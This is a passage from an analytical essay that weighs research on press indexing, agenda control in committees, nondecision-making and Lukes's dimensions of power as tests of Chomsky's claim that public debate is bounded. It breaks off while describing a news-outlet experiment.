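The higher figure deserves less weight, because both quantities in it are shares of the same total. A surge in White House statements would lower both at once, even if editors were paying no attention to Congress. The sample is also small. With only 17 periods, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.63 runs from about 0.2 to 0.85.

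The events of 1986 are better evidence than the correlations. According to Harris polls, public opposition to the policy was stable and averaged almost 60 percent. That spring, however, the White House and its allies put heavy pressure on opponents in Congress, accusing those facing re-election of being soft on communism. In June the House of Representatives reversed itself and approved $100 million, mostly in military aid. Congressional opposition had made up 19 percent of all the opinions in the *Times* before this campaign, but only 5 percent in the weeks leading up to the vote. Hostile opinion pieces also fell to the bottom of their earlier range, although three regular columnists kept attacking the policy. Because public opposition was stable, it does not explain these changes.

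The weakness of the study is that Bennett measured congressional opinion from the *Times* itself. The correlation would appear even if the paper had distorted its picture of Congress to suit its own editorial line, and the House votes suggest that the picture was distorted. The House rejected the aid by 222 to 210 in March and approved it by 221 to 209 in June, so the opposition had lost about a dozen votes. A paper that reflected the range of views in Congress would have kept quoting the 209 members who were about to vote no, but the *Times* seems instead to have followed the winning side.

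### Measuring Congress separately

The Langs had complained that Chomsky picked his own cases. The political scientists Zaller and Chiu (1999) avoided this in *Government's Little Helper* by working from a textbook's list of major events in American foreign policy. The list gave them 35 usable crises between 1945 and 1991 in which the United States used military force or considered it. They measured congressional opinion from votes in 11 of these crises and from floor speeches in 22. In the other two, Congress said nothing, and they counted its silence as support for the administration. To measure coverage, they had three students rate 25 paragraphs per crisis from *Time* and *Newsweek* as hawkish, dovish or neutral, according to how an ordinary American of the time would have understood them.

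The correlation between the hawkishness of Congress and that of the magazines was 0.63, the same as Bennett's lower figure. So the link Bennett found also held beyond the case of Nicaragua and with a different measure of Congress. But Zaller and Chiu measured the average slant of the coverage, while indexing is a claim about the range of views it includes. Two magazines can be equally hawkish on average even if only one quotes pacifists.

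The two crises on which Congress was silent reveal more about the limits on coverage. In March 1945 *Time* ran a one-sentence story, headlined "Major Development", reporting that a general from the Soviet-trained Polish army had become governor of Silesia, which extended Poland into what had been Germany. Zaller and Chiu could find only six paragraphs in the two magazines on the Soviet takeover of Poland, and ten on Kennedy's decision to send military advisers to Vietnam in 1961, although the build-up was an open secret in Saigon. They suggest that the press adjusts both the amount and the slant of its coverage to official debate. Two cases can't prove this, but they are what one would expect if issues that nobody in power disputes tend to drop off the agenda.

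A correlation also cannot show whether Congress leads the press or the press leads Congress. Journalists may follow Congress, politicians worried about re-election may follow journalists, or both may be reacting to the same events. Zaller and Chiu reasoned that timid politicians would echo the press mainly in votes, which are hard to avoid, while those who volunteer to make speeches tend to have convictions. If Congress were following the press, the correlation should be stronger for votes than for speeches. It was slightly weaker, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

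The possibility that journalists and officials react to events in the same way is harder to rule out. When the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, for example, both could be angry without taking cues from each other. Zaller and Chiu looked separately at nine crises in which American culture offered no obvious response, such as President Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur, and found about the same link between coverage and officials' views as before. This suggests that shared reactions don't explain the link, though nine cases is a very small sample.

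Events also affected the coverage, perhaps more than Congress did. The magazines were overwhelmingly hawkish in 1964, when Congress authorised force after reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, and fairly dovish during the Tet offensive of 1968. Zaller and Chiu estimate that falling support in Congress accounts for about two-fifths of the swing their model predicts. They attribute the rest to circumstances, such as a military setback in a war that was already dragging on. They chose which circumstances to include after exploring the data, so these proportions are rough.

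The link between congressional opinion and news coverage weakened after the Cold War. Zaller and Chiu added seven crises from the 1990s, in which a given change in congressional opinion went with only about a fifth as much change in coverage as in the earlier cases. When they returned to those earlier cases, they found that the link had always been weak when the enemy was not communist.

Two examples illustrate this greater independence. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush sent troops to Somalia to protect food deliveries, and *Time* and *Newsweek* turned sharply critical. They relied on aid workers and diplomats, and described the problems that later led to an American defeat. Somalia in 1992 is not among the seven added crises because Congress was not in session. In 1994 the magazines favoured military action in Haiti, although 81 percent of the speeches in Congress opposed it. Somalia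 is the better evidence of independence, because the magazines agreed with President Clinton over Haiti. Zaller and Chiu suspect that Cold War reporters were afraid to contradict the authorities in a crisis, and that later reporters chose among a wider range of sources by asking what was in the national interest.

### Whose dissent gets reported?

*Revising the Indexing Hypothesis* (Althaus, Edy, Entman and colleagues, 1996) examined the *New York Times*'s coverage of the 1985–86 crisis that led to the American bombing of Libya. It found that reporters went to foreign sources for opinions against the dominant policy, and that they overplayed some American politicians and neglected others. Drawing on an earlier version of the research, Zaller and Chiu report that the *Times* left out options that members of Congress favoured but the administration did not take seriously. The paper gave a great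 deal of space to any talk of the War Powers Act, which Congress might have used to restrain the president. It also gave much more attention to foreign governments, which could get in the way of an attack, than to members of Congress, who mostly could not.

Zaller and Chiu call this pattern "power indexing", because reporters follow the people who can affect what happens next. Power indexing fits the contra coverage better than Bennett's original hypothesis. A congressman who is about to lose a vote still holds his opinion, but that opinion no longer helps a reporter predict the outcome.

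Officials may influence the words journalists choose as well as the people they quote. In the spring of 2004, photographs showed American soldiers humiliating and hurting prisoners at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The Bush administration called it abuse by a few low-ranking soldiers. *When the Press Fails* (2007), by Bennett, Regina Lawrence and Steven Livingston, argues that leading American news organisations mostly adopted the word "abuse" and seldom wrote "torture", although they had evidence that harsh treatment was a matter of policy. The choice of word matters because people are more likely to ask who authorised torture by an army than abuse by a few guards.

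Bennett and his co-authors explain the press's preference for "abuse" over "torture" in covering Abu Ghraib by indexing, the tendency of news to follow the range of debate among officials. Few senior officials were willing to challenge the administration's account. *Some Dared Call It Torture* (2011), by Charles Rowling, Timothy Jones and Penelope Sheets, argues that Democrats in Congress did challenge it and that the press largely failed to report this. If so, Abu Ghraib is another case in which the news carried less dissent than there was in Congress.

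### The debate before the Iraq War

The most thorough count of sources in the news is *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), by the political scientists Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino. It covers all 1,434 stories about Iraq on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news from 1 August 2002 to 19 March 2003, the eight months before the American invasion. The networks quoted Bush administration officials more than anyone else. They seldom quoted domestic critics of the war, including Democratic politicians and antiwar groups, but often reported opposition from abroad.

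Counting arguments for and against the war would not have shown this. An earlier version of the study covered 908 stories on ABC and CBS. CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI* reports that 34 percent of the quotations in those stories supported the war, 30 percent opposed it and the rest were neutral. But nearly all of the opposing quotations came from foreigners, and one of the most prominent was Saddam Hussein. Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008) quotes Guardino and Hayes as saying that Americans who distrusted Bush's motives probably distrusted Saddam's arguments even more.

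In October 2002, 126 House Democrats, most of the party's members there, and 21 Democratic senators voted against authorising the Iraq war. But a majority of Democratic senators, including John Kerry and Hillary Clinton, voted for it, and the party did not mount a loud or united campaign against the war afterwards. Having passed the resolution, Congress was also unlikely to stop the invasion, while France was threatening to use its veto in the United Nations Security Council. Hayes and Guardino (2013), in *Influence from Abroad*, argue that reporters wanted conflict and balance in their stories, could not easily get them from Washington, and turned to foreign officials who seemed able to affect events.

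So viewers could hear a wider range of opinion than American officials offered, because the coverage included foreign critics. Most of those critics were officials too, though, and antiwar marchers in American cities still got little airtime.

Hayes and Guardino also argue that the foreign critics changed minds. According to the standard theory, Americans take their views on foreign policy from their own party's leaders, so when few Democratic leaders publicly oppose a war, ordinary Democrats and Republicans should have similar opinions. But in March 2003, more than 90 percent of Republicans supported the invasion, while support among Democrats was below half in many polls. Hayes and Guardino attribute this gap to the foreign critics, whose arguments reached Democrats and independents who followed the news and already leaned against war.

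Earlier research, such as Donald Jordan and Benjamin Page's study of 32 foreign policy issues from the late 1960s to the early 1980s, could not detect any direct effect of foreign voices on American opinion as a whole. Hayes and Guardino answer that totals can hide an effect on one part of the public. This is reasonable, but polls taken during a single debate cannot isolate the cause. Democrats had other reasons to distrust Bush, and many had a representative who had voted no. If Hayes and Guardino are right, their finding counts against the idea that narrowing the debate at home is enough to control opinion, because people can hear the missing arguments from abroad.

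None of these counts measures whether the people quoted accepted the premises of the debate. French officials opposed the war by arguing for a diplomatic solution, but a person can favour diplomacy while assuming that Iraq had forbidden weapons and had to give them up. A coder who marks each quotation as for or against the invasion will record the disagreement and miss the shared assumption. Researchers testing Chomsky's thesis would need to look for statements that deny the weapons existed, or deny that the United States had a right to invade even if they did.

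### Newspapers outside the United States

Archetti (2008), in *Unamerican Views*, argues that indexing does not hold outside the United States. She compared eight leading newspapers in the United States, France, Italy and Pakistan during the nine weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She broke down the front pages, editorials and each government's public statements into simple ideas about the attacks, such as "war", "tragedy" or "religious fanaticism". Then she counted the most frequent ideas that together made up at least half of everything she had recorded.

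| Newspaper | Ideas on its front pages | Ideas in its own government's statements | Share of front-page ideas also found in those statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* (US) | 24 | 34 | 67% |
| *Le Monde* (France) | 57 | 31 | 30% |
| *La Repubblica* (Italy) | 54 | 39 | 28% |
| *Dawn* (Pakistan) | 35 | 20 | 37% |

The United States was the only country whose front pages contained fewer ideas than its government's statements. Archetti attributes the differences partly to national interests, since French papers quoted many sources from Africa and the Arab world, where France has long been involved. Ideas about journalism also mattered. American reporters try to keep their own opinions out of the news, so they rely on politicians for interpretation, while French and Italian papers consider printing opinions part of their job. At the end of September, the writer Oriana Fallaci published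 a provocative article in *Corriere della Sera*, and the quarrel over it filled the paper for three weeks and displaced politicians from its most prominent coverage.

The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* strayed further from its government's statements than the *New York Times* did from the White House's, even though General Musharraf had taken power in a coup two years earlier. This does not fit the expectation that the press is most deferential where the state is least democratic.

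Archetti's comparison is not quite a fair test of the indexing hypothesis, because the attacks took place in the United States and the American government was deciding how to respond. French reporters had good reason to quote people other than French ministers, just as American reporters looked abroad before the Iraq War. French papers covering a French military intervention would be a better test. The contrast is also smaller than it looks in the table, because *Libération*, the other French paper, had 32 ideas on its front pages, compared with the government's 31.

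Her criticism of how researchers measure indexing is more damaging. *Le Monde* reproduced 55 percent of the French government's ideas, while the *New York Times* reproduced 47 percent of the American government's. By that measure there is more indexing in France, but by the measure in the last column of the table there is far more in the United States. Bennett counted opposition to a policy, Zaller and Chiu counted hawkish paragraphs, and others have counted themes or sources. Their results point in roughly the same direction, but their studies are not repeated tests of a single prediction.

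### Is following officials a fault?

The first part of Chomsky's claim, that public debate stays within limits, holds up fairly well for American coverage of foreign policy, especially during the Cold War. Prominent news organisations gave little respectful attention to opposition that no powerful person was voicing, even when polls showed that most of the public shared it. Sometimes they gave little attention to opposition from a large part of Congress. The claim is less certain for other subjects. Bennett expected indexing to be strongest on military, foreign and economic policy and looser on matters such as civil liberties. Most of this evidence also comes from a time when a few newspapers and three networks dominated the news. Rosen's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009) argues that the press could define legitimate debate so easily because members of its audience could not talk to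 one another, and that the internet has been weakening this power.

The best argument for journalists following officials is that elected officials, unlike journalists, answer to voters. Public opinion can also be ill-informed. Early in the contra debate, a *New York Times*/CBS poll found that many Americans did not know which side their government was backing. The *Times* used polls less later on, when the public knew more. But voters can only hold officials to account if they hear about the alternatives, and a press that waits for officials to raise an alternative may never report it.

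As a compromise, Bennett proposes that journalists normally give officials the leading voice, but turn to other people when official debate shuts out a stable majority of the public or when officials behave improperly. On his evidence, both exceptions applied to contra aid in 1986.

This is a sensible rule for deciding whose policy preferences deserve space, but it would have done little good in March 2003, when about seven in ten Americans supported the invasion of Iraq. The main justification for the war was false, and that was a bigger problem than any neglect of majority opinion by the networks. Journalists can check a factual claim without waiting for a majority or an opposition party to dispute it. In January 1962, a reporter asked Kennedy at a televised press conference whether American troops were in combat in Vietnam. Kennedy said no, and nobody challenged him, although the first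 American had died in combat there three weeks before.

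## How can the choice of options decide an outcome without silencing anyone?

When reporters wait for officials to raise an alternative, the officials get to choose the alternatives. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the American political scientist Schattschneider (1957) called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power" and said that whoever determines what politics is about runs the country.

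He argues that a modern society contains billions of possible quarrels but its government can deal with only a few, so every way of organising politics favours some quarrels over others. The simplest way to stop a quarrel is to give no public body the power to do anything about it. Another way is to have a bigger quarrel about something else, because people who care intensely about one conflict have little attention left for the rest. This suggests that lively debate could protect an undiscussed premise by keeping people's attention elsewhere.

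In the bounded debate Chomsky describes, opponents share their most important premises. Schattschneider, however, said that opponents in politics "can rarely agree on what the issues are", because each side gains power by defining them. He denied that politics resembles a college debate, in which both sides agree on the question beforehand. The two accounts are compatible only if politicians fight over which of their own issues should come first and leave alone any issue that would help neither side.

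Schattschneider offered all this as a way of looking at politics and said that a point of view cannot be proved. His claim about alternatives is easier to test in a committee, where the options are known and the votes are counted.

### A flying club chooses its planes

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), by the economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine, grew out of a meeting of a large flying club to which both men belonged. The club had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of which types. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. They would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

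The members could not compare every fleet with every other, since 300 fleets would make 44,850 pairs. Instead they answered a series of questions, and each answer eliminated many fleets at once. They settled on seven planes by 14 votes to 6, then tied 10 to 10 on the second type of aircraft. The club ended up with a fleet that Levine and Plott liked, even though a different fleet would have beaten each of the others, including the winner, in a head-to-head vote.

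A *Condorcet winner* is an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote. It has a strong claim to be what a group wants, because a majority would object to replacing it with any other option. The flying club's members were free to argue for that fleet, but it lost because the order of the questions eliminated it before they could vote on it directly.

One meeting cannot show how reliable the method is. The tie suggests it was not very reliable, since a single member could have tipped that vote either way. Levine and Plott therefore tested it in a laboratory.

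### Twenty-one people and five options

Levine and Plott gave 21 people five options and paid each person based on which option the group picked. Different people earned the most from different options. Because they set the payments, Levine and Plott knew how any two-way vote should go. Option 1 was the Condorcet winner. It would beat option 2 by 11 votes to 10, and options 3 and 4 by 14 to 7 each. Options 2, 3 and 4 formed a cycle, in which each would beat one of the other two and lose to the other.

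The rankings below are illustrative rather than the actual payments in the experiment, but they produce the same votes. Everyone ranks option 5 last, so it doesn't matter until later.

| Group | People | Favourite | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

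Option 1 is nobody's favourite, but 18 of the 21 people put it second. If the group votes on the options two at a time, in any order, option 1 wins.

Suppose that options 1 and 2 are large fleets and options 3 and 4 are small ones. The chair first asks whether the fleet should be large or small, which seems reasonable. If people vote for the side that contains their favourite, group A votes for a large fleet and everyone else votes for a small one, so small wins by 14 to 7. The group then chooses option 3 over option 4, also by 14 to 7, although 14 of its 21 members would have preferred option 1 to option 3.

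The chair can get other results by grouping the options differently. If options 1 and 3 have cheap planes and options 2 and 4 have expensive ones, option 4 wins when the chair asks about price first. Option 2 wins when the first question groups 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Both questions are reasonable and everyone votes freely, but in each case the first round eliminates the option with the best claim.

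Levine and Plott tried four agendas, each designed to lead the group to a particular option. Three worked, and the fourth failed after the group held a straw vote, an informal, nonbinding show of preferences.

The rankings in the table show why a straw vote can undo the agenda's effect. Groups C and D vote for a small fleet because they hope for option 4. After a straw vote, they can see that option 4 would lose to option 3, which they like much less than option 1. If they switch to a large fleet, it wins by 14 to 7, and option 1 then beats option 2 by 11 to 10. The outcome changes even though no one's preferences have, because the agenda worked only while members did not know one another's preferences.

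### What limits the agenda setter?

People vote strategically when they look ahead to the final result instead of backing their favourite at each step. With enough information, they can get a Condorcet winner chosen under almost any order of questions. It beats any single rival it faces at the end, so at each earlier vote a majority prefers the answer that leads to it over the answer that leads to something else.

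An agenda setter also has to guess how people will judge a bundle of options. Some members might vote to avoid their least favourite option, ignoring option 5 because everybody can see it will lose. Groups A, C and D would then choose a large fleet at the outset, and the chair's plan would fail even without a straw vote.

But strategic voting cannot help an option that is not on the agenda. Suppose the chair likes option 3, only the chair may make proposals, and the group gets option 5 if it rejects them all. The chair proposes option 3, and all 21 people accept it. Even if they know that most of them would prefer option 1, they cannot vote for it. If any member could propose an amendment, someone in group A could move option 1 and win 14 to 7. The right to propose amendments may therefore protect a majority better than the right to speak.

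Political scientists once thought that strategic voting left agenda setters with fairly little power. Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz pointed out in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) that this conclusion assumed one special procedure, in which members vote on two options at a time and the winner faces the next option. Congress and its committees often use other procedures. When Ordeshook and Schwartz considered all the agendas common in parliamentary practice, they found that setters had more influence even if everyone voted strategically, but they also proved that this influence has limits.

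Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, go further. Their agenda setter does not announce a list of proposals in advance but chooses each one after seeing the result of the last vote. In their main example the setter ranks four policies W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the policy in force is Z. There are three voters:

- Voter 1 prefers Z, then W, X and Y.
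- Voter 2 prefers X, then Y, Z and W.
- Voter 3 prefers Y, then Z, W and X.

The setter proposes Y, then X, then W over three rounds. Each proposal passes, although all three voters would rather have kept Z than ended up with W.

The voters cannot keep Z, because if it survived until the final round, the setter would propose Y, which would pass with the votes of 2 and 3. If the voters reject Y in the first round, the setter still has two rounds, enough to move from Z to Y and then to X. Rejecting Y therefore leads to X, while accepting it leads to W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y, and they accept X in the next round for the same reason. The setter gets her favourite policy, W, without any voter making a mistake.

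This works only if the voters' preferences are what Ali and colleagues call *manipulable*, meaning that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. The flying-club problem fails this test because no majority will vote to replace option 1 once it is in force. But Ali and colleagues prove that most problems with at least three dimensions pass, such as a bill covering taxes, defence and farming. Any problem to which the setter can add local spending projects or payments to particular groups also passes. A setter stuck on a narrow question can therefore gain by bundling it with others.

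The agenda setter also needs a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite models in which members can reopen the question indefinitely and the setter has much less power. She does best with a moderate number of rounds, so she may invent a deadline if there isn't one.

The theorem assumes voters who know everyone's preferences and can see several moves ahead, and real legislators know less. Still, there is some evidence that agenda control matters in practice. Ali and colleagues cite research finding that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence over policy, and that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with authority over procedure. Donors therefore seem to value control of the agenda.

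### Is a public debate like a committee?

Chomsky's example of a debate with a missing option is the one over the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Congress passed the act under rules that let some members decide which proposals came to the floor. If news coverage follows the range of debate among officials, those members also influence what the public hears about, and could narrow newspaper coverage without any editor intending it.

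The public is much less like a committee, because it has no chair with the sole right to make proposals and usually no final round. A newspaper reader can think of option 1 and try to persuade other people of it without anyone's permission. An agenda setter's power comes from rules that determine which options count, and public conversation has no such rules. An editor who leaves out an option only makes it harder to hear about, which is a weaker kind of control.

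Opinion polls, like straw votes, let people learn how many others share their view. Opponents of aid to the contras, for instance, could see from polls that they were in the majority. But a straw vote can defeat an agenda only if it includes the option that the agenda was designed to eliminate. Pollsters choose the questions, and someone who rejects a question's premise may find no answer that fits their view.

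In Levine and Plott's experiment, changing the order of the questions changed the result, though nobody changed their mind and people earned the same amounts from each option. This supports the idea that whoever defines the options can control a decision. It is not evidence that limits on debate shape what people think, which is a question for research on the effects of news. But it does suggest that the powerful may not need to shape what people think. If officials can keep an option from reaching a vote, a large majority in favour of it may make little difference. That would help explain how so many Americans could call the Vietnam War immoral while foreign policy debate in Washington continued from other premises.

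### Issues that never reach a vote

The flying club discussed all the fleets, but some proposals are never discussed at all. Political scientists began to argue about such proposals in the early 1960s, after Robert Dahl published *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of power in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed someone else's proposal and who had lost. He counted the people with the highest share of successes as the most influential, and he found that different people prevailed on different issues. Scholars who shared this approach became known as pluralists.

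Dahl's method misses power that keeps issues from reaching a decision. If a factory owner is so powerful that nobody dares to propose a tax on the factory, there is no decision to record as the owner's victory. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this side of power "nondecision-making". A nondecision occurs when a community's values, rules, power relations or use of force keep a grievance from coming up for decision. Deciding not to act is different, because a council that debates a tax and rejects it has made a decision.

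Their example comes from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small rural town they called Springdale. The school's administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet about them. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professional people like themselves. They could see that they would lose and might suffer for having tried, so nobody had to turn them down.

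Springdale is a persuasive case because Vidich and Bensman knew what the administrators wanted. The administrators had a grievance and a reason to hide it, and they did not complain publicly. Bachrach and Baratz used this case to answer the objection that nobody can observe a nondecision because it is something that doesn't happen. They agreed that a nondecision is invisible, but said that a researcher can observe the hidden grievance and the obstacles in its way.

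Bachrach and Baratz also counted only some obstacles as power. In their example, a sentry orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot, and the man stops. If he stopped for fear of being shot, the sentry had power over him. If he was a soldier who thought that people ought to obey sentries, he would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too, and they call this authority. The distinction matters for silence because fear and agreement look the same from outside. They thought that a researcher could usually infer the motive from the details of the situation, as courts infer intent. This is plausible in a town small enough for a researcher to talk to everyone involved, but much less plausible for a nation.

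### Smoke in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson tried to study nondecisions on a larger scale in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He wanted to know why many American cities had ignored dirty air for so long. His best-known evidence compares two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, Gary and East Chicago, which had similarly filthy air, though Gary was much larger. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

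Crenson attributed Gary's delay mainly to U.S. Steel, which had built the city and dominated its economy. East Chicago had several steel companies, none as dominant. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which had little to gain from raising the issue. U.S. Steel did not have to campaign against a pollution law, because local people expected it to object and acted accordingly. One campaigner recalled that company executives would agree that the smoke was terrible and then do nothing for or against a law. He thought an open fight would have helped.

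People in East Chicago breathed much the same air as people in Gary, in the same years, and their city did something about it. This counts against one innocent explanation for Gary's inaction, that people in the 1950s did not mind smoke or did not know it was bad for them.

It does not rule out the other explanations. The towns differed in size and political parties as well as employers, so two cases cannot show which difference mattered. East Chicago may have had an energetic official. Gary's residents may also have had more to lose, since in a town that depends on one company, putting up with smoke to protect your job may be sensible. The company's position would still have forced that choice on them, but making it is different from fearing punishment or not knowing about the danger.

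Crenson therefore added a statistical comparison of 51 American cities. He found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where local leaders thought industry was powerful, even among cities with similar levels of pollution. A single official or party is much less likely to explain a pattern across 51 cities than a difference between two. The comparison's weak point is that it measured power by reputation. If nobody in a town ever challenges the steel mill, the town's leaders may conclude that the mill is powerful, in which case the silence would have produced the reputation.

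### Quiet in an Appalachian valley

Crenson's townspeople may have disliked the smoke and kept quiet about it. Steven Lukes thought that power could also prevent the dislike itself. His *Power*, first published in 1974 and expanded in 2005, describes three dimensions of power. Dahl studied the power to win an open dispute, and Bachrach and Baratz added the power to keep a dispute off the agenda. Lukes added the power to prevent people from having grievances by "shaping their perceptions, cognitions and preferences", so that they accept their place in the existing order. His account is the closest of these to Chomsky's, since a premise that people have absorbed without noticing would be a good way to shape what they think and want.

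The best-known attempt to apply Lukes's idea is Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of the Clear Fork Valley, a very poor area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. According to *Extending Gaventa*, a conference paper on the book, a multinational company called the American Association held most of the valley's land and coal. Gaventa asked why people in such an unequal valley seemed so quiet when an outsider might have expected a revolt. He found the answer in the history of the company's control over land and minerals. That control kept some issues and voices out of politics, and in its extreme form it could lead people to accept and even defend an unjust arrangement.

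The anthropologist James Scott objected that Gaventa might have missed resistance that people hid from researchers as well as from the company. Scott thought that no system of domination wins complete consent, and that the puzzle is instead why people with so little power so often act as though they could win. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) called this one of the most useful criticisms of his book and accepted that asking why people are quiet can lead a researcher to underestimate their resistance.

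The valley's later history gives Scott some support. Over about forty years, two large community organisations grew up in the area and campaigned against destructive mining and unequal taxes. In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump won about 80 percent of the vote in the valley's four counties, a region that had once been strongly Democratic and unionised. A researcher who looked only at presidential votes would learn almost nothing about the campaigns against the mining companies.

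Both organisations grew out of activists' research into who owned the land. If people organised once they knew the facts, they had probably not been content before. But the researchers also mobilised residents around their findings, so they may have uncovered an old grievance or persuaded people to have a new one. Gaventa's account does not settle which. The answer matters a great deal to Lukes's theory, because if the grievance was there all along, the company had suppressed complaints without shaping anyone's wishes.

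### How can anyone tell power from indifference?

The pluralists thought that this line of research had a logical flaw. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him. Both protest and the absence of protest could then be taken as signs of oppression, so no behaviour could count against the theory. Polsby preferred to infer what people want from what they say and do. Raymond Wolfinger, another pluralist, argued in 1971 that nondecisions were very hard to study, because every town ignores countless possible issues and a researcher needs a good reason to say that one silence calls for an explanation and another does not.

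Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, made the narrower complaint that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate cases where a person deliberately keeps an issue off the agenda from cases where a community's habits and values keep it off without anyone arranging it. He counted inaction as evidence about power in a community if a researcher could show that it was intentional. He praised Crenson's ingenuity but said that the 51 cities in Crenson's study had become "little more than statistical artifacts", with too little left of the communities themselves.

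Polsby's objection is a good one against careless uses of the third dimension, and against defenders of Chomsky who treat agreement with a shared premise as proof of indoctrination. It is much weaker in the Springdale case, where the administrators had real grievances and a researcher had found out about them. Polsby's rule isn't neutral either, because taking a frightened worker's silence about the smoke at face value assumes that the worker doesn't mind it, which is the point in dispute.

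Debnam's distinction is useful, but requiring intention is too strict a test of whether debate is bounded. Herman and Chomsky say their filters mostly work without anyone planning the result. If they are right, a search for deliberate suppression would find little even where debate was tightly limited. Such cases are better described as bias than as an exercise of power, and the claim that the limits serve the powerful then needs separate evidence about who benefits.

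The defenders' main answer to Polsby is to compare similar places. A researcher can find a town with the same smoke and a less dominant employer and see whether people there complain, without having to decide what people in Gary really wanted. Lukes thought it fair to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, at least if they would not lose their jobs over cleaner air. Given that assumption, the comparison largely replaces the theory's appeal to "real interests". It also meets Polsby's demand for a claim that can be tested, because Crenson would have been wrong if towns with weak employers had been just as silent about their smoke.

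There are more than two possible explanations, though. Lukes quotes the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons people might put up with domination. They may be resisting in secret, or getting enough in return to make it worthwhile. They may care more about something else, such as the respect of their neighbours. They may not know their own interests, or may have no other way of seeing the situation. Force or habit may keep them obedient, or they may lack the means to fight. Tilly's last answer was "all of the above", and Lukes agrees that several reasons can apply at once.

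Evidence can distinguish some of the possible reasons for silence. Confidential interviews can separate people who are afraid to complain from people who have no complaint. A researcher can also look at what happened to anyone who did speak up, since repeated punishment suggests fear. A change in the balance of power, such as a dominant employer closing down or a secret ballot replacing a show of hands, provides better evidence. If complaints appear soon afterwards and people say they had felt that way for years, indifference is a poor explanation for their earlier silence. Bachrach and Baratz mention a related sign. When a suppressed issue does reach public debate, as black Americans' demands were doing in the South when they wrote, its opponents have to use openly the methods that had previously kept it quiet.

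None of this works as well for Lukes's third dimension. A person whose wishes have been shaped by power will report no grievance in a confidential interview, just as an indifferent person would. If the balance of power changes and complaints appear slowly, they may come from freedom or from somebody else's persuasion. Lukes has revised parts of the theory. He now says that he was wrong to define power as acting against another person's interests, because people can also use power to help others, and that he neglected how far a person's interests conflict with one another. Mäntysalo (2023), in *Lukes and power*, reports that critics still concentrate on the idea that there are objectively "real" interests, on Lukes's neglect of social structures, and on his focus on domination.

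The hardest part of testing Chomsky's thesis is finding a similar place for comparison. Crenson could compare Gary with a neighbouring town, but if the whole American press shares a premise, no American town can serve as the comparison. A researcher would have to compare the United States with another country, or with itself at another time, and these differ in far more ways than two steel towns in Indiana. During the Vietnam War, for example, Swedish newspapers could question America's right to fight more easily than American newspapers could, but this may have been partly because Swedish readers had no sons in the war.

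## Do agendas, frames and unstated premises change what people think?

An experiment removes the need to find a comparable country. If a researcher randomly assigns people different versions of the news, the groups should differ on average only in what they have read or watched, so a difference in their answers afterwards is probably due to the news. Such experiments can test whether limits on debate shape what people think, though usually only over days or weeks.

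### Agendas

Agenda-setting, the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important, got its name from a study of the 1968 presidential election. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, regardless of what the candidates were saying. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) compared the voters' answers with how heavily the newspapers, magazines and television networks that reached the town had covered each issue. Across five issues, including foreign policy and law and order, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

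A correlation that high is unlikely to be a coincidence, even with only five issues, but it does not show that the coverage came first. Editors may have been covering what voters already cared about, or editors and voters may both have been reacting to the war and the riots of that year.

Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder tested the direction of influence by changing the news themselves. They invited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch recordings of the network news every day for a week, without telling them that they had added stories to the recordings. In one experiment in 1980, some viewers saw added stories about weaknesses in American defences. These viewers ranked defence sixth among eight national problems at the start of the week and second at the end. Viewers who saw no such stories did not become more concerned about defence. In a later experiment, added stories about inflation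 had no effect, probably because people were already so worried about it.

Iyengar and Kinder also found that viewers who had seen the defence stories gave more weight to the president's record on defence when they judged him overall, an effect they called *priming*. Attention can change opinion this way without any argument. If voters think a president handles defence well and the economy badly, more news about defence will raise his rating, even if nobody changes their mind about either subject. However, the groups in these experiments were small, and the viewers knew researchers were studying them.

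King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran a more realistic experiment with 48 mostly small American news outlets. In each trial, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, and each prepared an article. The researchers tossed a coin to decide in which of two consecutive weeks the outlets would publish, so an unexpected event was as likely to fall in the week of publication as in the other week. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted related posts on Twitter.

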